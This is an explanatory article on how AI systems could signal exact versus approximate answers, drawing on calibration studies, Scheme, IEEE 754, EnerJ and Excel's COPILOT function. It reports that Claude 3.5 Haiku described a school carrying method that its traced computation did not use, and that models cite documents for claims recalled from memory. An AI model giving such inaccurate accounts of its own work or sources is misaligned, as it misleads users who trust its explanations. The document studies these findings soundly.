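# How AI systems should signal the difference between approximate and exact answers

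## Exactness, approximation and confidence

An exact answer is meant to match the truth with no error, while an approximate answer is meant only to come within some distance of it. In ordinary speech people mark the difference with words such as "about" and "roughly", and scientists mark it with error bars and a careful choice of digits. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give both kinds of answer, often without marking which is which. A model can use a calculator program to do a multiplication, or it can generate the digits directly, as it generates words, and the two results look the same on the screen. Much of the research on this problem has dealt with confidence, a probability attached to each answer. But confidence and exactness are separate properties, and a single multiplication can show the difference.

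### One product, four answers

A calculator gives 48,273 × 6,917 = 333,904,341. Someone without a calculator might work out that 48,273 × 7,000 is roughly 338 million, subtract 4 million for the extra 83, and answer "about 334 million". A bolder person might guess all nine digits and write 333,914,341, which has the fifth digit wrong. A more cautious person might say "perhaps 300 million".

Most people would call the nine-digit guess wrong and "about 334 million" right, even though the guess misses by only 10,000 and the rounded figure by 95,659, or 0.03%. This judgment is reasonable because the two answers imply different tolerances. An answer with value v and tolerance t is right if its error, |v − truth|, is at most t. An exact answer has a tolerance of zero, whereas "about 334 million" suggests rounding to the nearest million, which makes t half a million.

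"Perhaps 300 million" is harder to score. If the speaker rounded to the nearest hundred million, the tolerance t is 50 million and the answer is right. If a listener assumes it was rounded to the nearest ten million, t is 5 million and the answer is badly wrong. Nobody can settle which is correct because the tolerance was never stated. Many everyday figures have the same problem.

| Answer | Tolerance | Actual error | Right? | Reasonable confidence | Basis |
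|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333,904,341 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Near certain | Calculated by a tool |
| About 334 million | 500,000 (implied) | 95,659 | Yes | Near certain | Estimated |
| 333,914,341 | 0 | 10,000 | No | Low | Estimated |
| Perhaps 300 million | 50 million (one reading) | 33,904,341 | Yes, on that reading | Moderate | Estimated |

Confidence is the probability that the answer is right within its tolerance, so it changes when the tolerance changes. Someone who had to guess the middle digits should have very little confidence that the faulty guess, 333,914,341, is the exact product, but nearly full confidence that it is within half a million of it. The question "how sure are you of this number?" therefore has no definite answer until somebody fixes the tolerance, t. People blur this distinction when they use "perhaps", which describes confidence, almost interchangeably with "about",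 which describes tolerance.

Language models don't widen their ranges enough when they need to be surer, or at least small models from a year or two ago didn't. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked models for ranges on estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. When GPT-4o-mini was asked for ranges that would contain the truth 90% of the time, 63% of them did. When it was asked for 99%, 64% did. Across the models tested, ranges meant to be 99% certain contained the true answer only about 65% of the time.

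The nine-digit guess with one wrong digit is also realistic. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models almost 17,000 multiplications to do without tools. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, found a similar error in a larger model. GPT-5.2 multiplied correctly whenever both numbers were 126 or less, but answered 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414.

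The strongest models have since improved considerably. In *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025, updated June 2026), an informal test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right on every attempt, including 12,345 × 6,789, which is about the size of the example here. This improvement makes a wrong digit less likely, but it does not help a reader tell a calculated figure from a guessed one. Making that distinction requires a third property besides tolerance and confidence.

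### Basis

The basis of an answer is how the system obtained it. A tool may have calculated it, or the system may have looked it up, proved it, recalled it from training or estimated it. The same digits, such as 333,904,341, could come from any of these methods.

A citation doesn't reliably show whether an answer came from the cited document or from the model's memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, studied systems that fetch documents and then answer with references to them. They took a fact that appeared both in an answer and in the fetched passages, usually a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original answer, it had relied on memory rather than the passages. Across six fairly small models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory, though the rate also varied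 with how far the researchers shifted the date. In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of those remembered claims had a citation, about the same rate as for claims that came from the documents.

For this reason, several designs do not rely on the model to label the basis for its claims. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues that a note about sources in the answer's own text is of little use, because a model can fabricate the note as easily as the claim. It proposes recording which document or tool supplied each claim in structured data, separate from the prose, that someone can check independently. *INDRA* (2026) describes a tool for searching corporate archives that applies a version of this idea. Without using the model's own account of its sources, a fixed script compares the model's claims with the documents the model was given and tags any claim it cannot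 find there as outside knowledge.

### Quotations, dates, citations and code

The scheme carries over to answers that are not quantities, provided there is some way to say how far apart two answers are.

A quotation has zero tolerance, so it must reproduce the source's characters in the same order. A paraphrase is approximate, and its tolerance is something like "same meaning", which is much harder to measure. *TRACER* (2026), a system for AI agents that use tools, requires each sentence to come with a piece of source text that matches the tool's output character by character. Each sentence also needs a label marking it as quotation, compression (a summary of the source) or inference (a deduction or calculation from it). Even an approximate sentence therefore has exact evidence attached. Models are more likely to make up quotations from memory than quotations from a document they have been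 given, according to the *INDRA* paper.

Dates, like numbers, can be exact or approximate. Correct dates for the first Moon landing include "20 July 1969", which allows no error in the day, "July 1969", which allows a few weeks, and "the late 1960s", which allows a few years. A system that has only the decade to go on but states a day gives false precision, meaning more detail than the basis of the answer supports.

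Approximation works less well for citations, because a nearly correct one is often useless. A page number that is off by one still brings the reader close to the passage, but a wrong digit in a paper's identifier leads to a different paper or to nothing. An honest approximate citation has to describe the paper loosely, for example "a paper on this from around 2019, probably by the same group", so that the reader knows to search for it.

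A program is exact if it gives the output its specification requires on every permitted input. Passing a set of tests shows this only for the inputs tested, although a machine-checked proof can cover every permitted input. A specification can also allow approximation. If the task is to compute square roots to six decimal places, a program that always does so meets the specification exactly, even though most of its outputs are approximations. Labeling such an output only "exact" leaves unclear whether it equals the true square root or just meets the specification.

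### Calibration and discrimination

If a system attaches a probability to every answer, two tests can show whether those probabilities are any good. A system can pass one test and fail the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. In the standard definition, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, restate, a fraction p of the predictions made with confidence p must be correct. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with a number called AUROC: pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and a coin toss gives 0.5. (Usage varies. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated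 Metacognition* (2026), for one, uses the word "calibration" for what is here discrimination.)

If a model answers 1,000 questions, states 80% confidence in every answer and gets 800 right, it is perfectly calibrated. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) give a short proof in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. Calibration error compares the stated confidence with the share of correct answers at each confidence level. This model uses only one level, where both figures are 80%, so its error is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie. A reader therefore can't use the stated confidence to tell which 200 answers are wrong.

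Another model with the same accuracy might assign 95% confidence to 800 of its answers and 20% to the other 200. If 760 of the first group and 40 of the second are right, this model is also perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.875, and the reader has a fair idea of which answers to check first.

Calibration also depends on the questions. Suppose half of the constant model's 1,000 questions are geography, all answered correctly, and half are multiplication, with 300 of 500 right. The model is still perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but it is overconfident by twenty points on the multiplication questions. Matta and colleagues make the general point that a score that fits a benchmark as a whole can be badly off on any part of it. Calibration depends on tolerance too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) includes in its definition of calibration a rule for which answers count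 as the same, and a model may be calibrated under one rule but not another.

Real models show the same gap between the two properties. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of getting a confidence score and finds their calibration errors indistinguishable, all around 0.04. But the score based on consensus in the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence, where resolution measures how much accuracy differs between high and low scores. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong a quarter of the time. To reduce its errors to 5%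 by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or hand it to a stronger system. After one kind of training, a small model chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of mathematics questions and could solve 81.8% of them. The two rates nearly matched, but only 79.0% of the model's individual decisions were right, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every question. A different training method, which rewarded the model for each correct decision, raised that figure to 87.8%, so training can improve a model's ability to tell which questions it can solve.

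Confidence scores can be unreliable partly because of how they are obtained. Some are based on the probability that a model assigns to each word it generates, which can be low for reasons unrelated to doubt. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Sweden has beautiful lakes", where "lakes" might have a probability of 5% because "landscapes" and "cities" would also have fitted. A score's usefulness also depends on when the model is asked for it. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance, when the model was asked for it before working on the problem, and 0.791 when asked afterwards.

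Even on average, a model's stated confidence may not match its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy on average. Among the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

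### Why 99% is not exact

If a perfectly calibrated model writes a report with 1,000 figures and assigns each one 99% confidence, about 10 of them will be wrong. The chance that all 1,000 are right is about 1 in 23,000 if the errors are independent. Because every figure has the same score, the scores cannot help a reader find the wrong ones. A reader who needs a particular figure to be right has to check it, as they would without a score.

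Errors accumulate when answers build on one another. If a calculation takes 100 steps and each independently succeeds with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That probability falls below 50% at 69 steps. This is only a rough guide, because real steps can depend on each other and a system can notice and repair mistakes. But repair is far from automatic. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

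The assumption that errors are independent has some support in arithmetic. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had models add numbers of up to 100 digits and looked at the columns whose digits sum to 9 or 10, at or just below the threshold for carrying. For several models, assuming a fixed and independent chance of error at each of these columns came close to predicting where the first mistake would occur.

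An AI system can complete a very long task without mistakes if its error rate per step is low enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in over a million moves without a mistake by having several model calls vote on each move. For even odds of a clean run at that length, the error rate per move has to be below about 7 in 10 million, so 99% accuracy per move is far too low.

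### The objection that checkers fail too

A sceptic could take the million-move result as support for the view that "exact" is just a flattering name for very high confidence. Calculators have bugs, people mistype, and programs that check answers contain mistakes too. On this view, if a calculator is right with probability 0.999999999 and a model with probability 0.99, they differ only in degree, and a good enough model will close the gap.

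Some evidence supports the sceptic. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code, and it still made some addition errors because it sometimes skipped the tool or miscopied the tool's answer. In sanand0's multiplication test, the answer key was wrong because JavaScript, the programming language used to compute the expected products, had rounded the largest one. As a result, the test may have marked correct answers to that question as errors for about a year.

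The objection partly confuses tolerance with probability. The guess 333,914,341 is stated as an exact answer but deserves hardly any confidence, so exactness is not the highest degree of confidence. The objection is right that no procedure makes a zero-tolerance claim certain. Even a calculator's answer has some probability of being wrong, so labeling it "exact" does not guarantee that it is correct.

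A check and a confidence score fail in different ways. The JavaScript fault had a cause that a person could find, and it affected only products too large for the language's ordinary number type, which meant one of the seven questions on the list. After the fix, anybody could recompute the key and confirm it. By contrast, no line of code explains the ten bad figures among a thousand at 99%, and finding one of them does little to help locate the other nine. Sato makes a related argument about testing models. Anyone can rerun a single named failure, such as 127 × 82, and see whether the model or the grader was at fault, which a percentage of correct answers does not allow.

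A check can also be independent of the model's estimate of its own reliability, which matters because a model can be consistently sure of a wrong answer. *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, from MIT EECS, explains that asking a model the same question many times measures only how sure it is. Researchers there caught more confident errors by comparing the model's answers with those of models from other companies. A calculator is even more independent, because its result for 48,273 × 6,917 does not depend on how any model rates its own arithmetic.

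This reply covers only some of what people call checks. Abbas and colleagues tested a common automatic citation check, in which a second model scores how well a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from memory. On one model, it gave those claims a higher average score than the rest (0.329 against 0.214), although the altered passages they cited did not contain the stated value in any of the 35 cases. A learned scorer like this produces another confidence estimate, with the same difficulties as the first. A plain text search would have caught all 35, but only because the researchers had planted false values. In normal use, the remembered date and the date in the document usually agree, so a text search can confirm that the document supports the claim but not that the claim came from it.

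The failures with Gemini's code tool suggest that the check also has to cover the figure in the model's final answer. A correct sum in the tool's log doesn't help the reader if the model then writes a different one.

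## Exact and inexact numbers in Scheme, floating-point hardware and Excel

People usually add a figure to others, average it or compare it with a limit, so marking it as approximate does little good unless the mark carries over to the results they calculate from it. Scheme, a programming language that dates from 1975, has one of the clearest solutions to this problem.

### Scheme's two labels

Every number in Scheme is either exact or inexact, and a program can test which. Most active versions of the language follow one or both of two modern standards, according to the official list, *Scheme Standards*. The newer standard, R7RS, came out in 2013, and *Revised7 Report on the Algorithmic Language Scheme* (Shinn, Cowan and colleagues, 2022) gives a corrected text.

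In Scheme, a number's label depends on how the programmer writes it and how it is calculated. Whole numbers such as 3 and fractions such as 1/3 are exact, whereas 0.333 and 3.0 are inexact because they contain a decimal point. Under the standard's rules on *Exactness*, a result is exact if it comes from exact numbers through exact operations alone. A single inexact input normally makes the result inexact, so the standard calls inexactness "contagious".

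| Calculation | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 | 1 | Exact |
| 1/3 + 0.333 | about 0.6663 | Inexact |
| 0.5 + 0.5 | 1.0 | Inexact |
| The larger of 3.9 and 4 | 4.0 | Inexact |
| 0 × 0.333 | 0 or 0.0 | Either, depending on the version of Scheme |

Scheme labels the larger of 3.9 and 4 as inexact because the comparison relied on 3.9, which is inexact. If 3.9 is a rough measurement of something that is really 4.1 units long, then 4 is the wrong answer. The standard allows an exact result when an inexact number could not have changed it. For example, multiplying by an exact zero gives zero whatever the other number is, so the result can be exact.

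Scheme's label describes how an answer was obtained, not its margin of error or the confidence it deserves. The sum 0.5 + 0.5 has no error, yet Scheme labels it inexact, the same as an estimate that is off by half. The label also covers only what happened inside the program. If someone measures a table and types 7, Scheme treats the 7 as exact, although the standard's example of an inherently inexact quantity is a measurement.

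Programmers can remove the inexact label. In an example from the standard's section on *Numerical operations*, a program finds the simplest fraction within 1/10 of 0.3, which is 1/3, and labels it inexact. If the programmer first applies the conversion function `exact` to 0.3, the answer is still 1/3 but is labeled exact.

Labels matter most where a program depends on having an exact whole number. The Scheme standard, in its chapter *Standard procedures*, makes it an error to pick an item from a list using anything else, so a program can use 2 as the position but not 2.0.

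The label disappears when a program turns a number into a decision. If x is inexact, the test "is x greater than 100?" still produces an unlabeled true or false. A program that then returns 1 for true and 0 for false returns an exact number, however rough x was. *Exactness*, a message on a mailing list about Scheme's number system, raised this objection to an earlier version of the standard. It argued that the distinction is consistent among numbers but breaks down outside them, where the language would need inexact truth values and inexact choices between branches of a program. R7RS did not add these. It warns that comparisons of inexact numbers are unreliable and advises consulting a numerical analyst when in doubt.

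### The inexact flag in IEEE 754

Most computers handle fractions in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The usual standard, IEEE 754 (IEEE, 2019), requires an operation to signal "inexact" if its rounded result differs from what unlimited precision and range would have given. By default, the computer returns the rounded result and raises a flag that a program can check afterwards.

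Dividing 1 by 3 raises the inexact flag, but dividing 1 by 4 doesn't, because the standard 64-bit binary format can hold 0.25 exactly. Multiplying 48,273 by 6,917 doesn't raise it either, because the format can hold all nine digits of the product, 333,904,341.

This flag differs from Scheme's label in two ways. First, it shows whether an operation rounded its result, but not where the numbers came from. If a computer adds guesses of 300 million and 34 million, the sum needs no rounding, so the flag isn't raised. Second, the flag applies to the whole calculation rather than to a particular number. According to the GNU Project's manual for the C language, it stays raised until the program clears it. After a million operations, a raised flag shows only that at least one of them rounded.

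In practice, the inexact flag is set after almost every calculation, so programmers have little reason to check it. Most floating-point operations round, according to Oracle's guide to numerical computation, which adds that programmers can usually, though not always, ignore the signal. Programmers mostly do ignore it, and *Spying on the Floating Point Behavior of Existing, Unmodified Scientific Applications* reports that developers seldom use the standard's features for tracking arithmetic problems.

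The inexact flag becomes informative when a programmer expects no rounding. The GNU manual recommends clearing the flag, doing a calculation that should be exact, and then checking whether the flag is set. This check would have caught the faulty answer key in sanand0's multiplication test, where JavaScript silently rounded the largest product, but JavaScript gives programs no way to read the flag.

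Neither the flag nor Scheme's label gives the size of an error. Interval arithmetic, which IEEE lists among the uses its standard should support, bounds the error by storing a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. If one length is between 119 and 121 cm and another is between 84 and 86 cm, their sum is between 203 and 207 cm, so the tolerance grows from 1 cm on each length to 2 cm on the total. The computer rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up so that rounding can't exclude the true value. The result is guaranteed to contain the true value only if the starting limits do. If the first length is really 140 cm, the arithmetic still gives the same narrow range, which is wrong.

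### EnerJ's barrier between approximate and precise data

EnerJ, an extension of Java, closes the gap that Scheme leaves at yes-or-no decisions. Sampson, Dietl and colleagues designed it to save energy (*EnerJ*, 2011). Computers use a good deal of power to guarantee correct results, and some data doesn't need the guarantee. A few wrong pixels in a picture may go unnoticed, but a small error in the file's format can make the whole picture unreadable. EnerJ treats data as precise by default, and the programmer marks data that can tolerate errors as approximate, so that less reliable circuits that use less power can handle it.

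A compiler, which checks and translates code before it runs, then enforces the separation. It rejects any line that copies an approximate value into a precise variable, although it allows ordinary numbers to be copied the other way. It also rejects an instruction such as "if x equals 5, set the flag to true" when x is approximate, because the flag's value would depend on approximate data even though no number is copied from x. As in Scheme, a number that gives a position in a list must be precise.

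The researchers proved, for a simplified version of EnerJ, that approximate data cannot affect precise data at all. That version leaves out `endorse`, a function that converts an approximate value into a precise one. The full language needs it because a program eventually has to save, send or display its results, and from then on it must behave precisely. `endorse` doesn't test whether the value is accurate. By using it, the programmer vouches that any error will do no harm from that point on.

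Sampson and colleagues found that the programs they examined often had a long stage that could tolerate errors, followed by a final stage that could not. One program edited an image and then computed a checksum, a short code for detecting changes to the data. The natural place for an endorsement is therefore near the end of the program, so the approximate label tends to disappear just before a person sees the figure. Proof-Carrying Numbers, a later design for AI systems, instead applies its marks when it displays a number.

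EnerJ has only two levels, and it doesn't guarantee any limit on the error of an approximate value. The researchers considered finer levels with guaranteed limits but judged two sufficient for many programs. They estimated that a small number of marks in each program would allow energy savings of 10% to 50% on a proposed hardware design, with little loss of accuracy.

Forgetting to mark a value as approximate is much less dangerous in EnerJ than it would be in a language model's answer. EnerJ's labels control how the computer does the calculation, so the hardware computes an unmarked value precisely, and the only harm is some extra energy use. Leaving the mark off a language model's guess doesn't make the guess more accurate, and the reader may take it for a calculated figure.

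### Excel's COPILOT function

Excel users in Microsoft's test programs briefly had a way to mix model answers with ordinary arithmetic. On 18 August 2025, Pidgeon (2025), a director on Microsoft's Excel team, announced COPILOT, a function that sent a request to a language model and put the reply in a spreadsheet cell. Users could type =COPILOT("Summarize this feedback", A2:A20) just as they would type =SUM(A2:A20). ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel* reported that they could also place the function inside other formulas, including IF. An IF formula chooses between two results according to a test, so a model's answer could decide which one appeared. EnerJ's compiler blocks this kind of use unless the programmer endorses the value.

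In its documentation, Microsoft told people to avoid the COPILOT function for numerical calculations and to use Excel's native formulas for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". It also advised against using the results in financial reports or legal documents. The same formula could give a different answer each time Excel recalculated it, so Microsoft suggested replacing the formulas with their current values to keep the results stable.

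*Excel's COPILOT() Function Gets Facts Wrong*, a hands-on test by Office Watch, shows that the warnings were justified. The function listed 194 members of the United Nations, which has 193. The list included two observers, the Vatican and Palestine, so it must also have left out a real member. In another trial, small changes to a request for Australian airports should have made no difference, but Gold Coast Airport appeared in one list and not in another on the same sheet.

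Every COPILOT call in Excel came with a tooltip reading "AI-generated content may be incorrect", according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026). Because the warning appeared whether or not the answer was right, it could not help people find the wrong answers. The article suggests that Microsoft could have extended to COPILOT the disclaimer about financial information that Excel shows with stock and currency data. This might have reached more readers, but it would not have shown which totals depended on the model. Microsoft's documentation describes no mark on cells that called COPILOT, or on other cells that used their values.

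The function never reached ordinary subscribers. Microsoft's roadmap entry *Excel* (2025) listed general release for December 2026, but on 13 August 2026 the company announced that it would withdraw the function on 14 September. Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) gave only one reason, that the change "helps streamline the Copilot experience within Excel", and directed people to the Copilot side pane, a chat window beside the spreadsheet. The notice does not mention accuracy, so it is no evidence that wrong answers caused the withdrawal.

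### A total over COPILOT cells

Suppose a shop receives five emails asking for refunds, and an employee uses COPILOT to extract the amount from each one. The function returns 120, 85, 240, 60 and 95 dollars. The employee then adds them with SUM and gets 600. The addition is correct, but the third customer asked for 204 dollars, not 240, so the true total is 564.

The total looks like any other number in the spreadsheet. Someone who clicks on it sees =SUM(B2:B6), the same formula that would add five amounts typed from receipts. To learn that a model supplied the amounts, the reader has to check the formulas in those cells. SUM correctly adds the five amounts to get 600, but the total could still be wrong if the model's amounts are wrong.

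More cells make the problem worse, because small chances of error add up across cells as they do across the steps of a long calculation. The errors could still cancel out and leave a correct total, but only by luck.

Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds totalling more than 580 dollars. Only the false total exceeds this limit. The table compares what happens in Excel with what would have happened under the other three schemes, assuming the function's designers had labelled all its numbers as inexact for Scheme or approximate for EnerJ.

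| Scheme of marking | The total | The test "over 580?" |
|---|---|---|
| Excel | 600, no mark | Yes, no mark |
| IEEE 754 flag | 600, flag stays down because nothing needed rounding | Yes, flag still down |
| Scheme | 600.0, inexact | Yes, no label |
| EnerJ | 600, approximate | Compiler rejects the test until a programmer endorses it |

Scheme's rule would have marked the total as inexact, along with any average, tax calculation or annual figure later based on it. The mark would not have shown that the total was off by 36 dollars, or even that it was wrong, because it would have been the same if the model had read every email correctly. But readers could have seen from it that the total was not based entirely on exact figures, which Excel did not show.

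The assumption about the designers is essential, because Scheme's rule spreads the inexact label through calculations but doesn't determine which numbers should start with it. If a model read an email and returned the characters "240", Scheme would treat them as an exact whole number. The designers would have to make the function label everything it returned as inexact. That is easy in this case, because Excel has a record of which cells contain COPILOT formulas, so the label doesn't depend on the model reporting whether it guessed.

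If Excel copied Scheme's rule unchanged, it would mark almost every financial total as inexact. Excel stores its numbers in floating point, and Scheme's rule makes a price such as 19.99 inexact because of its decimal point. People would probably learn to ignore the mark, as programmers ignore the IEEE flag. A useful version would need a separate label for numbers from a model, so that people could tell harmless rounding in the last digit from a misread email.

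Excel already spreads one kind of mark in this way. If a cell contains an error, any SUM that includes it shows an error too. After the withdrawal, the results COPILOT had calculated stayed in workbooks as stored values, but Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* warns that a cell shows the error #NAME? once Excel recalculates it. The shop's total would then show #NAME? too. So Excel can carry a warning from the five cells to the total when the function no longer exists, but it had no equivalent mark for answers that might be wrong.

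Many of the old results won't show even that error. Before the deadline, Office Watch urged people to replace their COPILOT formulas with fixed values, and Microsoft had earlier suggested the same step for anyone who wanted stable results. This keeps the numbers but deletes the formulas, which were the only lasting record in the sheet that a model had produced them. The 240 then looks like a number somebody might have typed. So does a figure copied into a cell from the chat pane, since it never had a formula.

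## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, and what it says it did

Most chatbots, when asked how they got a figure, will give a clear, plausible account, but that account can be wrong. People therefore can't rely on it alone to tell calculated figures from estimates. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, then asked it what it had done. The model got the sum right, but its description of its method was mostly wrong.

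### Two pathways to 95

The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version of Claude that Anthropic released in October 2024. Current systems often do arithmetic by running code, but addition without tools is convenient to study because the right answer and the textbook method are well known.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the sum through the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which are hard to interpret directly because the same part of the network does many unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate much of Haiku's processing with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something recognizable, such as a number that ends in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others as Haiku reached an answer.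 Because the imitation is imperfect, they tested their explanations on Haiku itself by suppressing or swapping features and checking whether the output changed as expected.

Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel pathways to add 36 and 59. In the imprecise pathway, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway dealt only with last digits, and there a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Haiku, like many people, has memorized the addition table for single digits. The two pathways combined to give 95.

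Haiku got an exact answer partly by estimating. This can work because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. Of the candidates 85, 95 and 105, an estimate of 92 is closest to 95. An estimate of 101 would have led to 105, which has the right last digit but is off by ten. This description is simplified, because the features raise and lower the probabilities of many answers at once.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school. It said it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. The researchers traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same features as before.

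Haiku's account is partly true, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But it includes a carrying step that did not appear in the trace, and it leaves out the estimate. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to do them through a separate process that shapes its internal workings directly, so the explanation need not match the method.

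This example covers one sum in one model, and the researchers got satisfying results from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a good trace captures only a small part of the model's computation, so this one could have missed a carrying step. The example shows that a model's account of its arithmetic can't be trusted without checking, but it doesn't show how often such accounts are wrong.

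A second example from the same study shows that it may be unclear how to label the basis of an answer. When completing an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicted the year 1995. The journal began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active again. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Haiku had at least partly calculated the year, probably from a remembered founding date, though most readers would assume that a model had either looked it up or remembered it.

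Other models add in other ways. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) studied four models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families and found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In their example, a model adds 347 + 231, which is 578. When the researchers replace the activity of its units group with activity from 261 + 512, whose sum ends in 3, the answer becomes 573. In the smaller Llama model, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 33% to 68.5% of additions, depending on the digit. The experiments used only sums without carrying, but they suggest that a correct description of how Haiku adds could be wrong for another model that gives the same answers.

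### Sums that need a longer look ahead

People add from right to left, so they know about each carry before they need it. A language model writes from left to right and often has to choose the hundreds digit before it has worked out the tens and units. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models predict carries by looking only one column ahead. They tested Mistral-7B, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B, all fairly small.

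| Sum | Total of the tens column | Carry into the hundreds | First digit from one-column lookahead | Correct first digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 13 | 1, whatever the units are | 4 | 4 |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 0 or 1, depending on the units | 3 or 4, by guessing | 4 |
| 256 + 142 | 9 | 0 or 1, depending on the units | 3 or 4, by guessing | 3 |
| 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 | 28 | 2 or 3, depending on the units | 8 or 9, by guessing | 9 |

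With two numbers, the carry is ambiguous only when the tens digits total 9. Ambiguous totals become more common with more numbers, because the units column can carry more than 1. With four numbers it can carry up to 3, so any tens total ending in 7, 8 or 9 is ambiguous. That is 9 of the 37 possible totals, compared with 1 of 19 for two numbers. If each total is equally likely and the model guesses at random when the total is ambiguous, it should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two numbers and 87.8% with four. The researchers tested sums of up to 11 numbers and found that this rule gave a close upper limit on the accuracy of the Mistral and Gemma models.

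One-column lookahead explains where these models tend to fail, but for two numbers it fits less well than these figures suggest. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9, more than for any other total. If the digits are evenly spread, a model that guesses in those cases should get about 95% of first digits right. The larger Gemma model got 98.8%, so it must have been right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases, where guessing would get about half right.

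When the models got the first digit wrong, they often wrote later digits that kept the answer close to the correct sum. For 246 + 155, which is 401, a model that started with 3 tended to answer 391 rather than 301. For 256 + 142, which is 398, a model that started with 4 gave 400. "About 400" would be a good answer, but the model gave the approximation as if it were exact.

A program could spot the risky sums from the question alone by looking for columns whose digits add up to 9 or close to it, but it could just as easily do the addition itself.

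Neural networks can learn to look further ahead. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained very small networks of the same general type only on addition. Their model for five-digit numbers made at most one mistake per million sums. It sorts the columns into those that certainly carry, those that certainly don't, and those that add up to exactly 9 and carry only if the column to their right does. It combines this information across all five columns before it writes the first digit, so it can correctly start the answer to 55,555 + 44,445 with a 1.

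Long carries are rare, so the researchers added extra examples of them to the training data. They estimate that a carry runs through all five columns in only 0.002% of sums, so a network that failed only on these sums would still score 99.998% on a random test. An earlier single-layer network was about 99% accurate and failed on sums such as 77,778 + 22,222.

Quirke and colleagues worked out the network's method and checked that it handled every kind of difficult case, as well as measuring its accuracy, because the ten billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers are too many to test comfortably. This is a better reason to trust an answer than the network's output saying it is right. But they could do this only because addition has simple rules, which let them list the difficult cases in advance. Even here the result was somewhat fragile. When they built the addition network into larger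 ones and trained those to subtract as well, some of the combined networks were only 99.999% accurate, making up to ten times as many mistakes as the original.

### Signs of error inside the model

Most chatbots are far too large and general for this kind of verification. A more modest hope is that a model could warn the reader when its answer is unsound. To do this, the model must contain some sign of the error, be able to put it into words, and do so without being asked. Experiments have had much more success with the first requirement than with the other two.

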